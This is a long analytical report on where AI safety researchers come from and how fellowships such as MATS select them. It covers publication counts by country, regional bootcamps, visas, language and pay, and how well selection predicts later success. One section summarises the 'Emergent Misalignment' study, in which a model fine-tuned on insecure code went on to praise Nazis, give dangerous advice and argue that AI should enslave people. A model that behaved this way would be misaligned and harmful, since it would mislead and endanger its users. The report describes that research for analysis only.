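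| 2019–2024 | Articles | Growth | Top-cited articles | Top-cited as a share of the country's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 | 4% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 | 19% |

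China produced 57% as many articles as the United States over the whole period, but its output grew much faster. If both countries' output grew fairly steadily, China was publishing roughly 75–85% as many articles as the United States by 2024.

A Chinese article was about as likely as an American one to be top-cited. Equal citation rates don't prove equal quality, because researchers often cite colleagues in their own country, which helps any country with a lot of them. But the rates are good evidence that researchers read the Chinese articles. India's articles were much less likely to be top-cited. Their newness can't explain this, because ETO compares each article only with others from the same year.

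France, Italy and Japan complete the top ten. Six of the ten countries are not English-speaking, and together they account for 47% of the top ten's total.

An earlier count by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, 30% of them (about 13,500) with American authors. The newer count has fewer American articles, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, a year when Americans published considerably more. ETO's data or model must have changed between the two counts, so the fall in the American share from 30% to 21% is not evidence that American research has declined.

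The ratio between two countries is somewhat safer to compare, since missing information about authors lowers both totals. ETO's earlier analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, found that 58% of top-cited articles had American authors and 20% had Chinese authors, a ratio of 2.9 to 1. The latest figures give a ratio of 1.8 to 1. China has probably been catching up, although a change in which articles the model selects could also have narrowed the gap.

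### What counts as safety

ETO uses a very broad definition that covers AI safety, security and related concerns. In its list of companies, Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, ranks eighth with 93 articles, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a lot of research on their own websites, which a database of scholarly articles can miss. But the broad definition probably also includes work such as helping self-driving cars recognise pedestrians in fog. In the hand-picked collection of 200 safety papers that a team of PhD students mapped, OpenAI and Anthropic each produced more papers than any university.

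The definition matters most for China. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that the five institutions that produced the most AI research from 2017 to 2022 were all Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with nearly 20,000 articles. When ETO counts only safety research, even broadly defined, the United States moves into first place. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports Georgetown figures showing that safety made up 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021, but only 1% of Chinese ones.

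A stricter definition, limited to the risk that advanced systems escape human control, would probably widen the American lead. If it kept, to use made-up percentages, 20% of the American articles in the table and 5% of the Chinese ones, the United States would have about 2,400 and China about 340, a ratio of seven to one instead of less than two to one. Two people using different definitions could therefore look at the same articles and disagree about whether China is a major producer of safety research.

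ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so China's true total on the broad definition is higher than 6,772.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese AI safety research to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese researchers later attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. An internationally connected group then set up a national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. A student in Beijing can therefore find a supervisor who takes AI safety seriously without applying to a programme in Berkeley. A recruiter who judged Chinese interest by applications to Western fellowships would probably underestimate it.

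Article counts by institution give little support to the idea that safety research comes mainly from elite universities. Carnegie Mellon had the most articles (646), followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), MIT (452) and Stanford (445). Tsinghua had the most top-cited articles (145), followed by Carnegie Mellon (126). Of the eight universities and research institutes among the ten leading organisations, only MIT and Stanford are on Rose's list. The other six include the Technical University of Munich, with 340 articles.

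These totals favour large institutions. Tsinghua is not on Rose's list, but like the École Polytechnique it is extremely hard to get into, so its success is weak evidence about universities that are easy to enter.

### Where people studied and where they work

Counts by country have the same weakness as other counts based on affiliations. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that related Georgetown data assigns authors to the country of their institution, not the country they came from.

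Three hypothetical researchers who grew up in Warsaw would be counted differently. One takes a degree there and stays to do safety research at a Polish university, and only this researcher adds to Poland's total. Another takes the same degree, moves to London for a job and counts as British. The third goes to Stanford after school, joins a company in San Francisco and counts as American. A survey like Rose's would also record the third as a graduate of an elite university.

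The person who studied in Warsaw and moved to London is especially informative to a recruiter, because a university outside the English-speaking world produced a researcher whom a leading employer wanted. Counts of papers miss such people. They also miss the person who went to Stanford, but a recruiter could have met that person by visiting Stanford.

Even the people counted as non-Anglophone are a mixed group. An Oxford graduate who takes a job in Paris counts as French, and someone in Prague who works for a California nonprofit will probably count as American.

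### The team behind *Emergent Misalignment*

*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and six others, is a good test of how much affiliations reveal. The team further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples dealt only with code, but the retrained model praised Nazis, gave dangerous advice or argued that AI should enslave people in about 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions.

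A comparison suggested that the apparent intention behind the code caused the effect. When the team kept the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the trained model stayed well behaved. In that setting, giving the user the code was no longer deceptive. Many other researchers have since studied the effect, and *Nature* published a version of the work.

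Of the eight authors, only Anna Sztyber-Betley was at a university outside the English-speaking world, the Warsaw University of Technology. She works in an institute of automatic control there, according to Science in Poland's *Advanced AI models can develop hidden ‘toxic’ behaviour, researcher warns*. Betley and Owain Evans listed Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and Evans also listed the University of California, Berkeley. Tan was at University College London, Niels Warncke at the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, Martín Soto at the UK's AI Security Institute and Xuchan Bao at the University of Toronto. Nathan Labenz was independent.

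ETO's rule would count the paper once each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Poland. Poland would be included only because of Sztyber-Betley. Without her, the paper would count only for English-speaking countries, wherever the other seven had grown up or studied. Science in Poland's *Narrow AI tuning can trigger harmful behavior, Warsaw study finds* made the opposite simplification by presenting an international team's work as a study from Warsaw.

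The authors have published only some details of how they entered the field. Betley's MATS profile describes more than ten years as a software developer, a move into AI safety in 2023, and places at ARENA and on the Astra Fellowship. It doesn't name a university, so he could belong to any of the groups above. Tan earned a first degree at Stanford, spent a year building robots at a start-up in Singapore and then began a PhD in London. Tan would be listed simply as British in a count by country, and would be included in a count of elite graduates because of the Stanford degree.

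Betley's career change is better documented than his education. It took him through the field's two main cities, London for ARENA and Berkeley for Astra. His case shows that an engineer can enter the field in mid-career and be the lead author of a major paper two years later, but it isn't evidence that someone can easily do this without leaving home.

He has since presented this work at the University of Warsaw's mathematics and computer science faculty, where the Effective Altruism UW Student Group invited him to speak about language models' ability to describe their own behaviour. Students there could ask an established researcher questions without travelling abroad, as people at Berkeley or Oxford can most weeks.

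### ML4Good and other regional programmes

ML4Good runs free residential bootcamps in the regions where participants live, for people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. *ML4Good Summer 2026 Bootcamps Applications Open* (2026) describes separate camps for technical work and for policy and strategy, each lasting eight full days and taking about 20 people. The technical camps borrow from ARENA but are less demanding, and they include some policy so that participants can decide which kind of work suits them.

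In its *Autumn '26 Re-application*, ML4Good asks people to choose a camp in their own part of the world, to reduce travel and build regional communities. A typical camp has received 130 to 150 applications. Staff have interviewed about 40 people and accepted 20, or roughly one applicant in seven. The camps are therefore harder to get into than BlueDot's courses but easier than SPAR's latest round. Participants agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation and to answer surveys afterwards.

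In 2026 ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had first written for a funding application. ML4Good chose which outcomes to count before surveying its alumni, so it couldn't pick the most flattering ones afterwards. The assessment includes the survey's response rate, a cost per outcome that covers all the programme's expenses, an estimate for alumni who did not reply, and the assessment's limitations. The estimate for non-respondents partly corrects for the fact that alumni with good news are usually more likely to reply, but it depends on assumptions about how much the two groups differ. Very few training programmes in the field have published this much.

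Camps have cost about €30,000 each on average, or €1,500 per participant, and most of the money has gone to staff. Each new researcher would cost €15,000 if 10% of participants entered the field, or €30,000 if 5% did. Both amounts are within the wide range that Arb estimated for AI Safety Camp. They exclude what participants pay for travel and are based on the assumption that nobody would have entered the field without the camp.

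ML4Good hasn't yet tested that assumption by following up with the people it rejected, though it aims to do so for its next cohort. The 20 or so people each camp rejects after an interview would make a reasonable comparison group. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for such programmes objects that the camps mainly exist for their three best participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 or so combined, so comparing the last people admitted with the first people rejected would miss most of the benefit. The objection is fair, but the three best participants are also the most likely to have found another way into the field.

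Data on outcomes from other continents are even scarcer. An audit of 17 programmes included none based in Africa, Latin America or Asia. Two of the better-known African programmes, ILINA in Nairobi and AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town, are in countries where universities work largely in English. Their results would therefore be a poor guide to the chances of a graduate in Dakar or Cairo.

In Latin America, ML4Good joined with AI Safety Colombia to run a ten-day camp for people from the region who could already write some code. *ML4Good Colombia Applications Open* lists the camp's aims as faster progress in deep learning, an overview of safety research and policy, and contact with others who want to do the same work. The announcement was published before the camp, so it includes no results.

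ML4Good's first Asian camp seems to have been in Singapore in September 2025. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Safety Bootcamp* lists another in Hong Kong for 2026. In India, AI Safety India planned to begin a course in mid-2025 using a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. CeSIA says that ML4Good, which also uses the book, reaches 250 students a year, consistent with about a dozen camps of 20 people. Such figures measure attendance, which can grow without a programme producing more researchers.

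### Distance, visas, language and pay

Programmes that need people to meet reach fewer countries than remote ones. Kairos's remote programme, SPAR, reached 55 countries in autumn 2025. Its Pathfinder programme, for people who organise campus groups, had 65 fellows at 51 universities in only 11 countries. Some of the gap would exist even if Kairos recruited equally hard everywhere, because a remote programme can take one person from a country, whereas a campus group needs enough interested students in one place. Still, a student in most of those 55 countries probably has no Kairos-supported group nearby.

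The Bay Area attracts organisers as well as researchers. In *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, keesbrinkmans (December 2026) described flying across the world to launch a two-week programme in San Francisco for people who want to start safety organisations. The team decided to launch only a week ahead, and within days it had 30 participants and was turning away strong candidates. Moving that fast is possible in a city full of suitable people, but anyone abroad who needed a visa appointment would have had almost no chance of attending.

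Visas are a bigger obstacle to jobs. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, has a yearly limit of 85,000 for most employers, and far more people usually want one. In September 2025 the US government added a $100,000 charge, initially for one year, to many new applications for workers abroad. A large AI company could pay that for a researcher it badly wanted, but for a small nonprofit it could be as much as a junior employee's annual salary. Safety organisations don't seem to publish how many job offers fall through because of visas.

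English can be a barrier even for people who train in their own country. ML4Good teaches all its camps in English, including those in France. This makes sense because a group from all over Europe may have no other language in common, and most of the papers and jobs are in English. So are the forums where newcomers post their work, such as LessWrong. Someone who can follow a technical paper in English may still struggle to write an engaging post or to sound keen in an interview. ML4Good added a 15-minute interview because so many applicants were using AI to write their applications.

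Using AI to improve one's English can also hurt an application. MATS (2026) examined its selection of that summer's fellows and found that reviewers were in effect penalising applications that detection software marked as AI-written, although the programme had no explicit policy on this. MATS recommends a clear rule, partly to make selection fairer, but doesn't report results by first language. People writing in a second language have more reason to ask a model for help, so an unstated penalty probably affects them more.

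Good references are also harder for these researchers to get, because the most helpful ones come from people at AI safety organisations, and cities such as Warsaw and Bogotá have few such organisations. Remote programmes such as SPAR partly solve this problem.

Money is the last obstacle, and it affects people differently depending on where they live. ML4Good pays for teaching, meals and accommodation, but participants normally pay for their own travel. Those who need help with travel costs can get it, with a past limit of €180 per person. That would cover many flights within Europe but not a long-haul ticket, which is another reason to hold camps in each region. ARENA has run courses of four to five weeks that covered travel and accommodation but paid no stipend. In one MATS survey, only 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend.

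Low living costs can also help. A $1,500 stipend from a remote camp might cover a couple of weeks in London or a couple of months in Bogotá, so the same grant could support more people if they stayed where they were. Finding a permanent job afterwards is difficult because most safety employers are still in the Bay Area or London. Unless one of them will hire remotely, a researcher who didn't need a visa to train in Bogotá eventually needs one to work.

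## How fellowships select applicants and how well selection predicts success

A fellowship can remove several of these obstacles at once for a researcher whose university is unknown to employers in London or the Bay Area. MATS offers fellows starting in January 2027 a $19,200 stipend, free housing and food, and a US J-1 visa if they need one. Fellows also work with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic or Redwood Research, who can later tell employers how good they are.

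### What a place is worth

Teaching is only part of what fellows gain. In a survey of 123 MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 said the programme had helped them by improving their skills. A stronger CV got 30 mentions, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21, together more than twice as many as skills. In the 2024 survey of 72 alumni, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS, although 15% had made none of the kinds of connection covered by the survey.

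A fellowship should help someone from an unranked university more than a Stanford graduate, who already has a famous university on their CV and has probably met researchers through professors or friends. People from unranked universities often have neither advantage. MATS has not published its survey results by university, so this is only a reasonable guess.

Getting into MATS is much harder than getting an extension once there. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, about 80% of the fellows who applied for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months in recent rounds got one.

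### How MATS chooses

MATS has become much harder to enter. Kidd reports that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% is a share of everyone who applied at the first stage. Among people who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. MATS has also become more selective with mentors, accepting all who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for its early 2026 programme.

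The latest round closed to applicants in September 2026 and had three stages, as MATS describes it:

1. Applicants described their background, wrote some short answers and usually two long ones, and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. They also named two references, whom MATS contacts only for some of the people who get further.
2. People applying to do experimental research took one or two tests, which covered research judgement and coding. The coding test takes three to five hours. Those who passed chose which mentors to apply to.
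3. Mentors read the applications, often held interviews or set tests of their own, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS made its offers by matching the mentors' rankings with the applicants' preferences.

MATS accepts applicants from any background and does not require earlier work on AI safety. It advises applicants to take part in programmes such as SPAR, ARENA and ML4Good, and to publish their work. People from any university can do both, but SPAR and ML4Good reject most applicants.

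A set of 31 analyses of MATS application records, dated 10 May 2026, gives far more detail. It is also the source of the warning that reviewers in effect penalised AI-written applications. The set is unsigned, and its remarks about software bugs and "project memory" suggest that an AI coding agent produced most of it. Whoever ran the analyses had access to confidential records, but MATS doesn't appear to have published any statement about them.

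For summer 2025, the analysis has 1,454 complete applications and mentors' ratings of 106 fellows, which matches the 7% Kidd has given in public. Its text is less reliable than its numbers. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* says that applicants have become less formally qualified, but in its table the share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% in summer 2024 to 35% in early 2026, while the share with a doctorate rose from 20% to 28%. The column for summer 2026 adds up to only 75%, so it must be missing some people. Where the text and the tables disagree, the figures below come from the tables.

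MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the people who applied for summer 2026.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The largest cut came before any mentor had read an application. An AI model graded each applicant, and for experimental research MATS combined the grades like this:

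score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical grade was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS multiplied the research grade by 0.85 for applicants whose experience was in a neighbouring field, and by 0.6 for those from a distant one. A biologist changing careers could lose a fifth of the maximum score this way, even with top marks for research.

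The formula has no term for the applicant's university, but the model graded people on their background. None of the 31 analyses tests whether attending a famous university raised the model's grades or a mentor's ranking, so they can't show whether MATS favours elite graduates.

### Where fellows had been before

Fellowships seem to take few people from earlier programmes. One researcher went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal. Eighty of them (12.4%) had done another programme first, and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards. The share who had done an earlier programme was 15.1% at MATS and 9.5% at ERA.

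MATS shared the most participants with SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA (7). Even if all 29 had joined MATS after the other program, they would be only 13% of the 218 MATS fellows in the dataset. The real share is probably higher, because some people leave part-time camps off their profiles and SPAR has grown.

The low share could mean that fellowships find capable people who never needed a camp, or that camp alumni apply and rarely get in. Telling which would require knowing how many camp alumni applied. The published results do not cover universities either, but public profiles usually list degrees, so anyone with access to the dataset could probably work out where most of the 647 first studied.

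### How well early judgements hold up

Lawrence Chan, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argues in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) that people take rejections too seriously. OpenAI had twice rejected Chan for an internship without an interview, and a workshop organiser had once said Chan was probably not good enough at maths to contribute to AI safety.

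Reviewers have little time for each application. Berkeley expects first-round reviewers for its AI PhD programme to spend around ten minutes on each one. That is long enough to recognise the name of a university or a professor, but hardly long enough to judge the quality of an unfamiliar project. Educational background, grades and number of publications are quick to read, but Chan considers them relatively weak signs of research success.

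An anonymous senior safety researcher sent Chan ratings of 60 people who had been new to the field when the researcher first met them. Each person was scored from 1 to 10 on how promising they had seemed then and how promising they seemed now. The average score barely changed (by 0.05 points), so the first impressions had been neither too harsh nor too kind overall. But the changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large given that most scores were between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

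The researcher reconstructed the first impressions from memory, knowing how everyone had done. People who know an outcome tend to remember their predictions as closer to it than they were, so the real first impressions may have been less accurate. The impressions also came from meetings, and a good work test might predict success better. Still, if an expert who has talked to 60 newcomers in person can miss the two best, a fellowship that reads 2,000 application forms will also miss some of its best applicants.

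### What the MATS records show

In the three rounds from winter 2024–25 to early 2026, applicants to MATS took a standard coding test made by CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with who got in and with how mentors rated the fellows. Mentors rated fellows' skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

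| Round | Chance that an accepted applicant outscored a rejected one | Correlation of test scores with mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings explained by application features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 71% | −0.11 | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 70% | −0.18 | 34% |
| Early 2026 | 78% | +0.02 | 26% |

In the second column, 50% would mean the test was no better than a coin toss at telling accepted applicants from rejected ones. It did much better than that, but fellows with higher scores did not tend to get higher ratings. Pooling the three rounds gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14.

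The last column comes from MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* and covers everything the analysis measured about an application, such as the coding score, the level of degree and, in the later two rounds, reviewers' scores. These percentages are too high, because a model with several predictors and few people will always explain some of the variation by chance. For the 57 fellows of winter 2024–25, three to five random predictors would explain 5–9% of the variation on average, so that round's 8% is no evidence that the applications predicted anything. The standard correction reduces the other two figures to about 25% and 12–15%.

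Flaws in the mentors' ratings partly explain why selection predicts them weakly. A mentor who likes a fellow tends to give high marks for everything, and a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation across the four marks. Some mentors are also stricter than others. If two mentors' ratings of the same fellow correlated at 0.5, even a perfect measure of ability could explain only half of the variation in one mentor's ratings.

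References also show how much contact with the field helps applicants. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, but only 7.2% of the other 1,953. Such a referee is not essential, since 140 of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked did not have one.

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looks at whether these references also predict good work. In the early 2026 round, fellows with a referee at a safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the others. But once the analysis took reviewers' scores into account, knowing the type of referee did not improve the prediction. Because there were so few fellows, this is only weak evidence that a reviewer who has read the whole application has little reason to prefer someone for having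 a contact at a safety organisation such as Redwood Research.

Applicants also had to put AI risks in order, and scored higher the closer they came to a reference answer. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the closest fifth and 3.8% of those in the furthest fifth. Taking part in more kinds of AI safety activity made almost no difference. Outsiders can learn the field's usual views from a free course, but a question that scores agreement with those views will still put off some capable people who disagree with them or haven't yet come across the arguments.

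Publications are probably the most useful thing an applicant can show. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that reviewers' scores for publication record contributed most to predicting which fellows from the two latest rounds would later publish. The model was tested on the same few dozen people it was trained on, so its predictions look more accurate than they are.

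Rejected applicants can reapply, and about a quarter of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of the returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some had no doubt improved since, and others had probably come close the first time.

The analysis recommends dropping the CodeSignal test or giving it less weight. MATS still had a coding test in its latest round, though possibly a different one. MATS has since banned applicants from using AI to write their applications unless a particular form or test allows it.

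People in the field disagree about whether MATS selects for the right things. One critic told Kidd that the typical fellow had become worse with each recent round, and that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd thinks the second claim is wrong. He replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all consistently risen, and that most mentors now want people who can run experiments well. In the analysis, however, mentors' average ratings stayed flat from summer 2024 to early 2026, at 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10. The critic mainly wants people who think deeply about strategy and care about the risk, so the two could reach opposite conclusions about the same fellow.

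### Why a good test can look useless

Coding ability may still matter even though coding scores did not correlate with ratings. Everyone with a rating had got into MATS, and most people with low coding scores had not. Observing only people who scored high weakens a correlation, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose that a test has a correlation of 0.5 with research ability among all applicants, and a fellowship admits the 5% with the highest scores. Those scores lie close together. If applicants' scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation among fellows is only 37% of what it was among applicants. With *r* for the correlation among applicants and *u* for the ratio of the two standard deviations, the correlation among fellows is

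*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

which comes to 0.21. The test explained 25% of the variation in ability among applicants but explains only about 4% among fellows, although it is exactly the same test.

When a fellowship selects on several criteria at once, it is also harder to tell how well each one predicts success. Someone admitted with a poor coding score must have impressed the mentors in another way, perhaps with an excellent paper. Among those admitted, that other strength can cancel out the advantage of the strong coders or even reverse it. This may be why MATS fellows with a referee in academic machine learning had lower ratings than the others (7.18 against 7.67), since a professor's support is unlikely to make anyone a worse researcher.

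MATS's overall score weakens as a predictor in the same way. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* found that an applicant whom mentors ranked had an 82% chance of scoring higher than one they did not rank. Among the 791 applicants who had reached the mentors, the chance was 68%. Some of this drop is artificial, because most low-scoring applicants never reached a mentor who could have ranked them.

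Anthropic and OpenAI ran a joint group of mentors and set their own five-hour test, which 87 applicants completed. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the correlation between MATS's score for these applicants and their test result was only 0.05. All 87 had already passed at least two rounds of selection, so the correlation among all 2,203 applicants would probably have been higher.

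The effort of applying can also select applicants. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that interview scores did little to help organisers of Yale's effective altruism group narrow down applicants for their student programme. In some terms the organisers had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so they rejected few low scorers. But everyone had filled in a form, done some reading and turned up for an interview, and the organisers think this effort had already filtered out the people who would have done badly.

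Range restriction makes it hard to judge claims about how well an applicant's university predicts success. BlueDot decided that university was a poor predictor, but it may have looked only at people it had already accepted. University might still have been informative about the applicants BlueDot rejected.

### Evidence on prestige from other fields

Nobody has published a test of whether a famous university predicts success in an AI safety fellowship. Economics departments face a similar choice when they admit PhD students. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,320 applications to one leading economics programme from 2013 to 2019 and traces which programmes the applicants entered. For those who applied in the first three years, it also records who became an assistant professor.

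One study found that graduates of the "Ivy Plus" universities (the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago) were twice as likely as everyone else to get into a top-ten programme. An Ivy Plus degree had a larger effect than either test scores or referees' opinions.

Ivy Plus graduates were also much more likely to become assistant professors at top-ten departments, which is some evidence against favouritism. If committees had been admitting weaker people because of where they had studied, those people should have done worse afterwards. Bai and colleagues conclude that they can't rule out that the committees were using the information efficiently and fairly. Ivy Plus students have already passed a very demanding selection at 18, so their degrees probably reveal something about ability.

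Professorships are an imperfect measure of success because they also depend on a committee's choice. If hiring committees favor famous universities as much as admissions committees do, Ivy Plus graduates would get more of the jobs even if they were no better than other candidates. A fellowship that judged its selections by fellows' later job offers would have the same problem. Blind reviews of fellows' papers would be a fairer test.

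The results on references are perhaps more useful to people choosing fellows. Referees who wrote letters for several applicants had more influence than those who wrote for only one, and this was justified because their ratings distinguished better between strong and weak applicants. They also tended to be more prominent economists, who are limited in number. A brilliant student at a college where nobody knows one can't get the most persuasive kind of letter. AI safety has the same shortage, since only about one in nine applicants to MATS had a referee at a safety organisation.

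Research on professors helps show how much of a person's record to credit to the place where they work. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) summarises a study of 78,000 American faculty members by Zhang and colleagues (2022), which found that professors at elite universities publish more largely because they have more funded PhD students and postdocs to work with. Zhang and colleagues matched pairs of mid-career researchers, one of whom had moved to a place with more of this help and the other to a place with less. They attributed the gap in publications to the extra help rather than to differences in talent.

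*Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) also finds that success depends heavily on where researchers work. Professors in the United States who had trained abroad wrote more of the most-cited 1% of papers than those who had trained at home. Comparing professors at the same institution, in the same field, at the same rank and in the same year eliminated 96% of this difference, but most of the foreign-trained professors' lead in total papers remained. Matching people by institution can't show whether good universities make researchers more successful or just hire those who would have succeeded anyway.

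*The European research elite* (2025) examines the most productive academics in 11 European countries and finds that features of their institutions were weak predictors of who belonged to this group. It interprets this as support for the idea that some people have an unusual inner drive to do research wherever they are. The evidence came from academics' reports of their own attitudes and behaviour, so it may overstate the role of drive.

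None of these studies followed new graduates into a fellowship, but they give selectors a reason to be careful when judging applicants by their publication lists. Two papers from a student in a large Stanford lab, with postdocs to help and plenty of computing power, may be less impressive than one from a student who worked alone in Bogotá.

### The missing comparison

A fellowship may pick excellent people without changing what they go on to do. In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's training programmes, including MATS, SPAR, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Two had published the response rate of the survey behind their results, and one had published a full cost per outcome. None had decided before a round began which outcomes it would count.

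MATS relies on what its alumni report. In the 2024 survey, 78% thought that, without the programme, they would "probably" or "possibly" never have produced their publication. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a one in ten chance. Only 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

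Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety sooner, so it deliberately chooses the strongest applicants, even if many of them would eventually have entered the field. He added that the funder Coefficient Giving has done detailed, unpublished evaluations of MATS.

Kidd was more doubtful about a commenter's suggestion that MATS pick at random among its best applicants for one round. He pointed out that mentors volunteer their time, want to choose whom they work with, and would be unhappy with fellows assigned by lottery. The most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear, and Kidd expects human-level AI within a few years, so he thinks a weaker round could do lasting harm.

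These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but the audit instead proposed that programmes look up what had happened to people they had already turned down. That would not change who gets in or take up mentors' time. Programmes have the old application scores, and staff can find most people's jobs and papers online, although they may need applicants' consent to use their data this way.

### How a near-miss comparison would work

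The proposal is a near-miss comparison between applicants who scored just above the cutoff and those who scored just below it. BlueDot could run this kind of comparison on its own applicants. If the higher-scoring group later does much better, the programme is probably the reason.

As an invented example, suppose several fellowships pool their records and find 200 people who narrowly got in and 200 who narrowly missed out. Half of each group attended elite universities as undergraduates. Eighteen months later, researchers who don't know who got in count how many have full-time safety research jobs.

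| | Narrowly got in | Narrowly missed out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite graduates | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 8 points |
| Other graduates | 40 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 22 points |
| Everyone | 90 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 15 points |

The fellowships' 45% conversion rate overstates their effect, because 30% of the people they rejected also became researchers. Two thirds of the 90 fellows who became researchers would probably have done so without the fellowships, which therefore added about 30 researchers.

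In this example, a fellowship adds nearly three times as many researchers by admitting a hundred other graduates as by admitting a hundred elite graduates, because most of the successful elite graduates would have found another way in. A fellowship that looked only at its own alumni would still want more elite graduates, since their conversion rate is higher (50% against 40%). Different numbers could easily reverse the conclusion, and nobody knows which are closer to the truth because no fellowship has published figures for the second column.

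The comparison needs a lot of people. With 200 in each group, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 9 points. A single fellowship with 20 people on each side of its cutoff would have a margin of about 30 points and would learn almost nothing. The gap between 8 and 22 points is even harder to establish, because its margin would be about 18 points even with the pooled records in the example.

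Applicants just above a cutoff are slightly stronger than those just below. Researchers usually deal with this by using a regression discontinuity design, in which they plot success against application score, fit a line on each side of the cutoff and measure the jump between the lines at the cutoff. This works best where a score decides who gets in. At MATS the score decides only who reaches the mentors, and most of those people don't get an offer. The 63 applicants on MATS's waiting list for summer 2026 would be a better comparison group, as long as the analysis accounts for any who later got a place.

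Some rejected applicants will join a different fellowship, which makes the first one look less useful than it is. If 40 of the 200 near-misses had gone to ERA or Pivotal, the 15 points would measure the first fellowship's benefit over whatever else was available, rather than over no fellowship at all. A funder deciding whether to pay for more places at one fellowship still needs that comparison.

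Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection also can't show whether a fellow took a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have gotten. To find out, someone would have to ask employers who their second choice was.

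## Whether recruiting at prestigious campuses misses good researchers

A fellowship can choose only from the people who apply, and they usually have to hear about the field from someone first. Many students hear about it from a university group. Funders have put a lot of effort into groups at famous universities, mainly because able students are concentrated there, every group has fixed costs, a few people do most of the valuable work, and personal contacts lead to more contacts. Most of the debate about this focus took place within the effective altruism movement, before AI safety had many student groups of its own, but the arguments apply to both.

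### Density and numbers

In late 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports effective altruism groups, launched a programme to put full-time staff on a small number of campuses. CEA quoted Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who said she knew of nowhere else with so many extremely gifted people in one place at the age when they settle on their values and careers.

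Education Next (2025) describes a study by Jonathan Wai and colleagues, which found that a tiny number of universities produced a large share of American presidents, senators, Nobel laureates and chief executives. It also describes research by the economist Raj Chetty's team, which found that attending an Ivy Plus university itself raises a student's chance of reaching an elite position. Part of these graduates' success therefore comes from the university rather than the ability they arrived with.

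Test scores from before university avoid this problem. *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools* compares scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test marked out of 1600. At about 50 colleges, at least a quarter of students scored 1510 or higher, the median at Harvard and Princeton. If a public university has 30,000 undergraduates and a quarter of them scored that high, it has 7,500 such students, compared with about 3,500 among Harvard's roughly 7,000 undergraduates. The comparison may overstate scores at the less selective colleges, because many stopped requiring them and applicants with low scores tend not to submit them.

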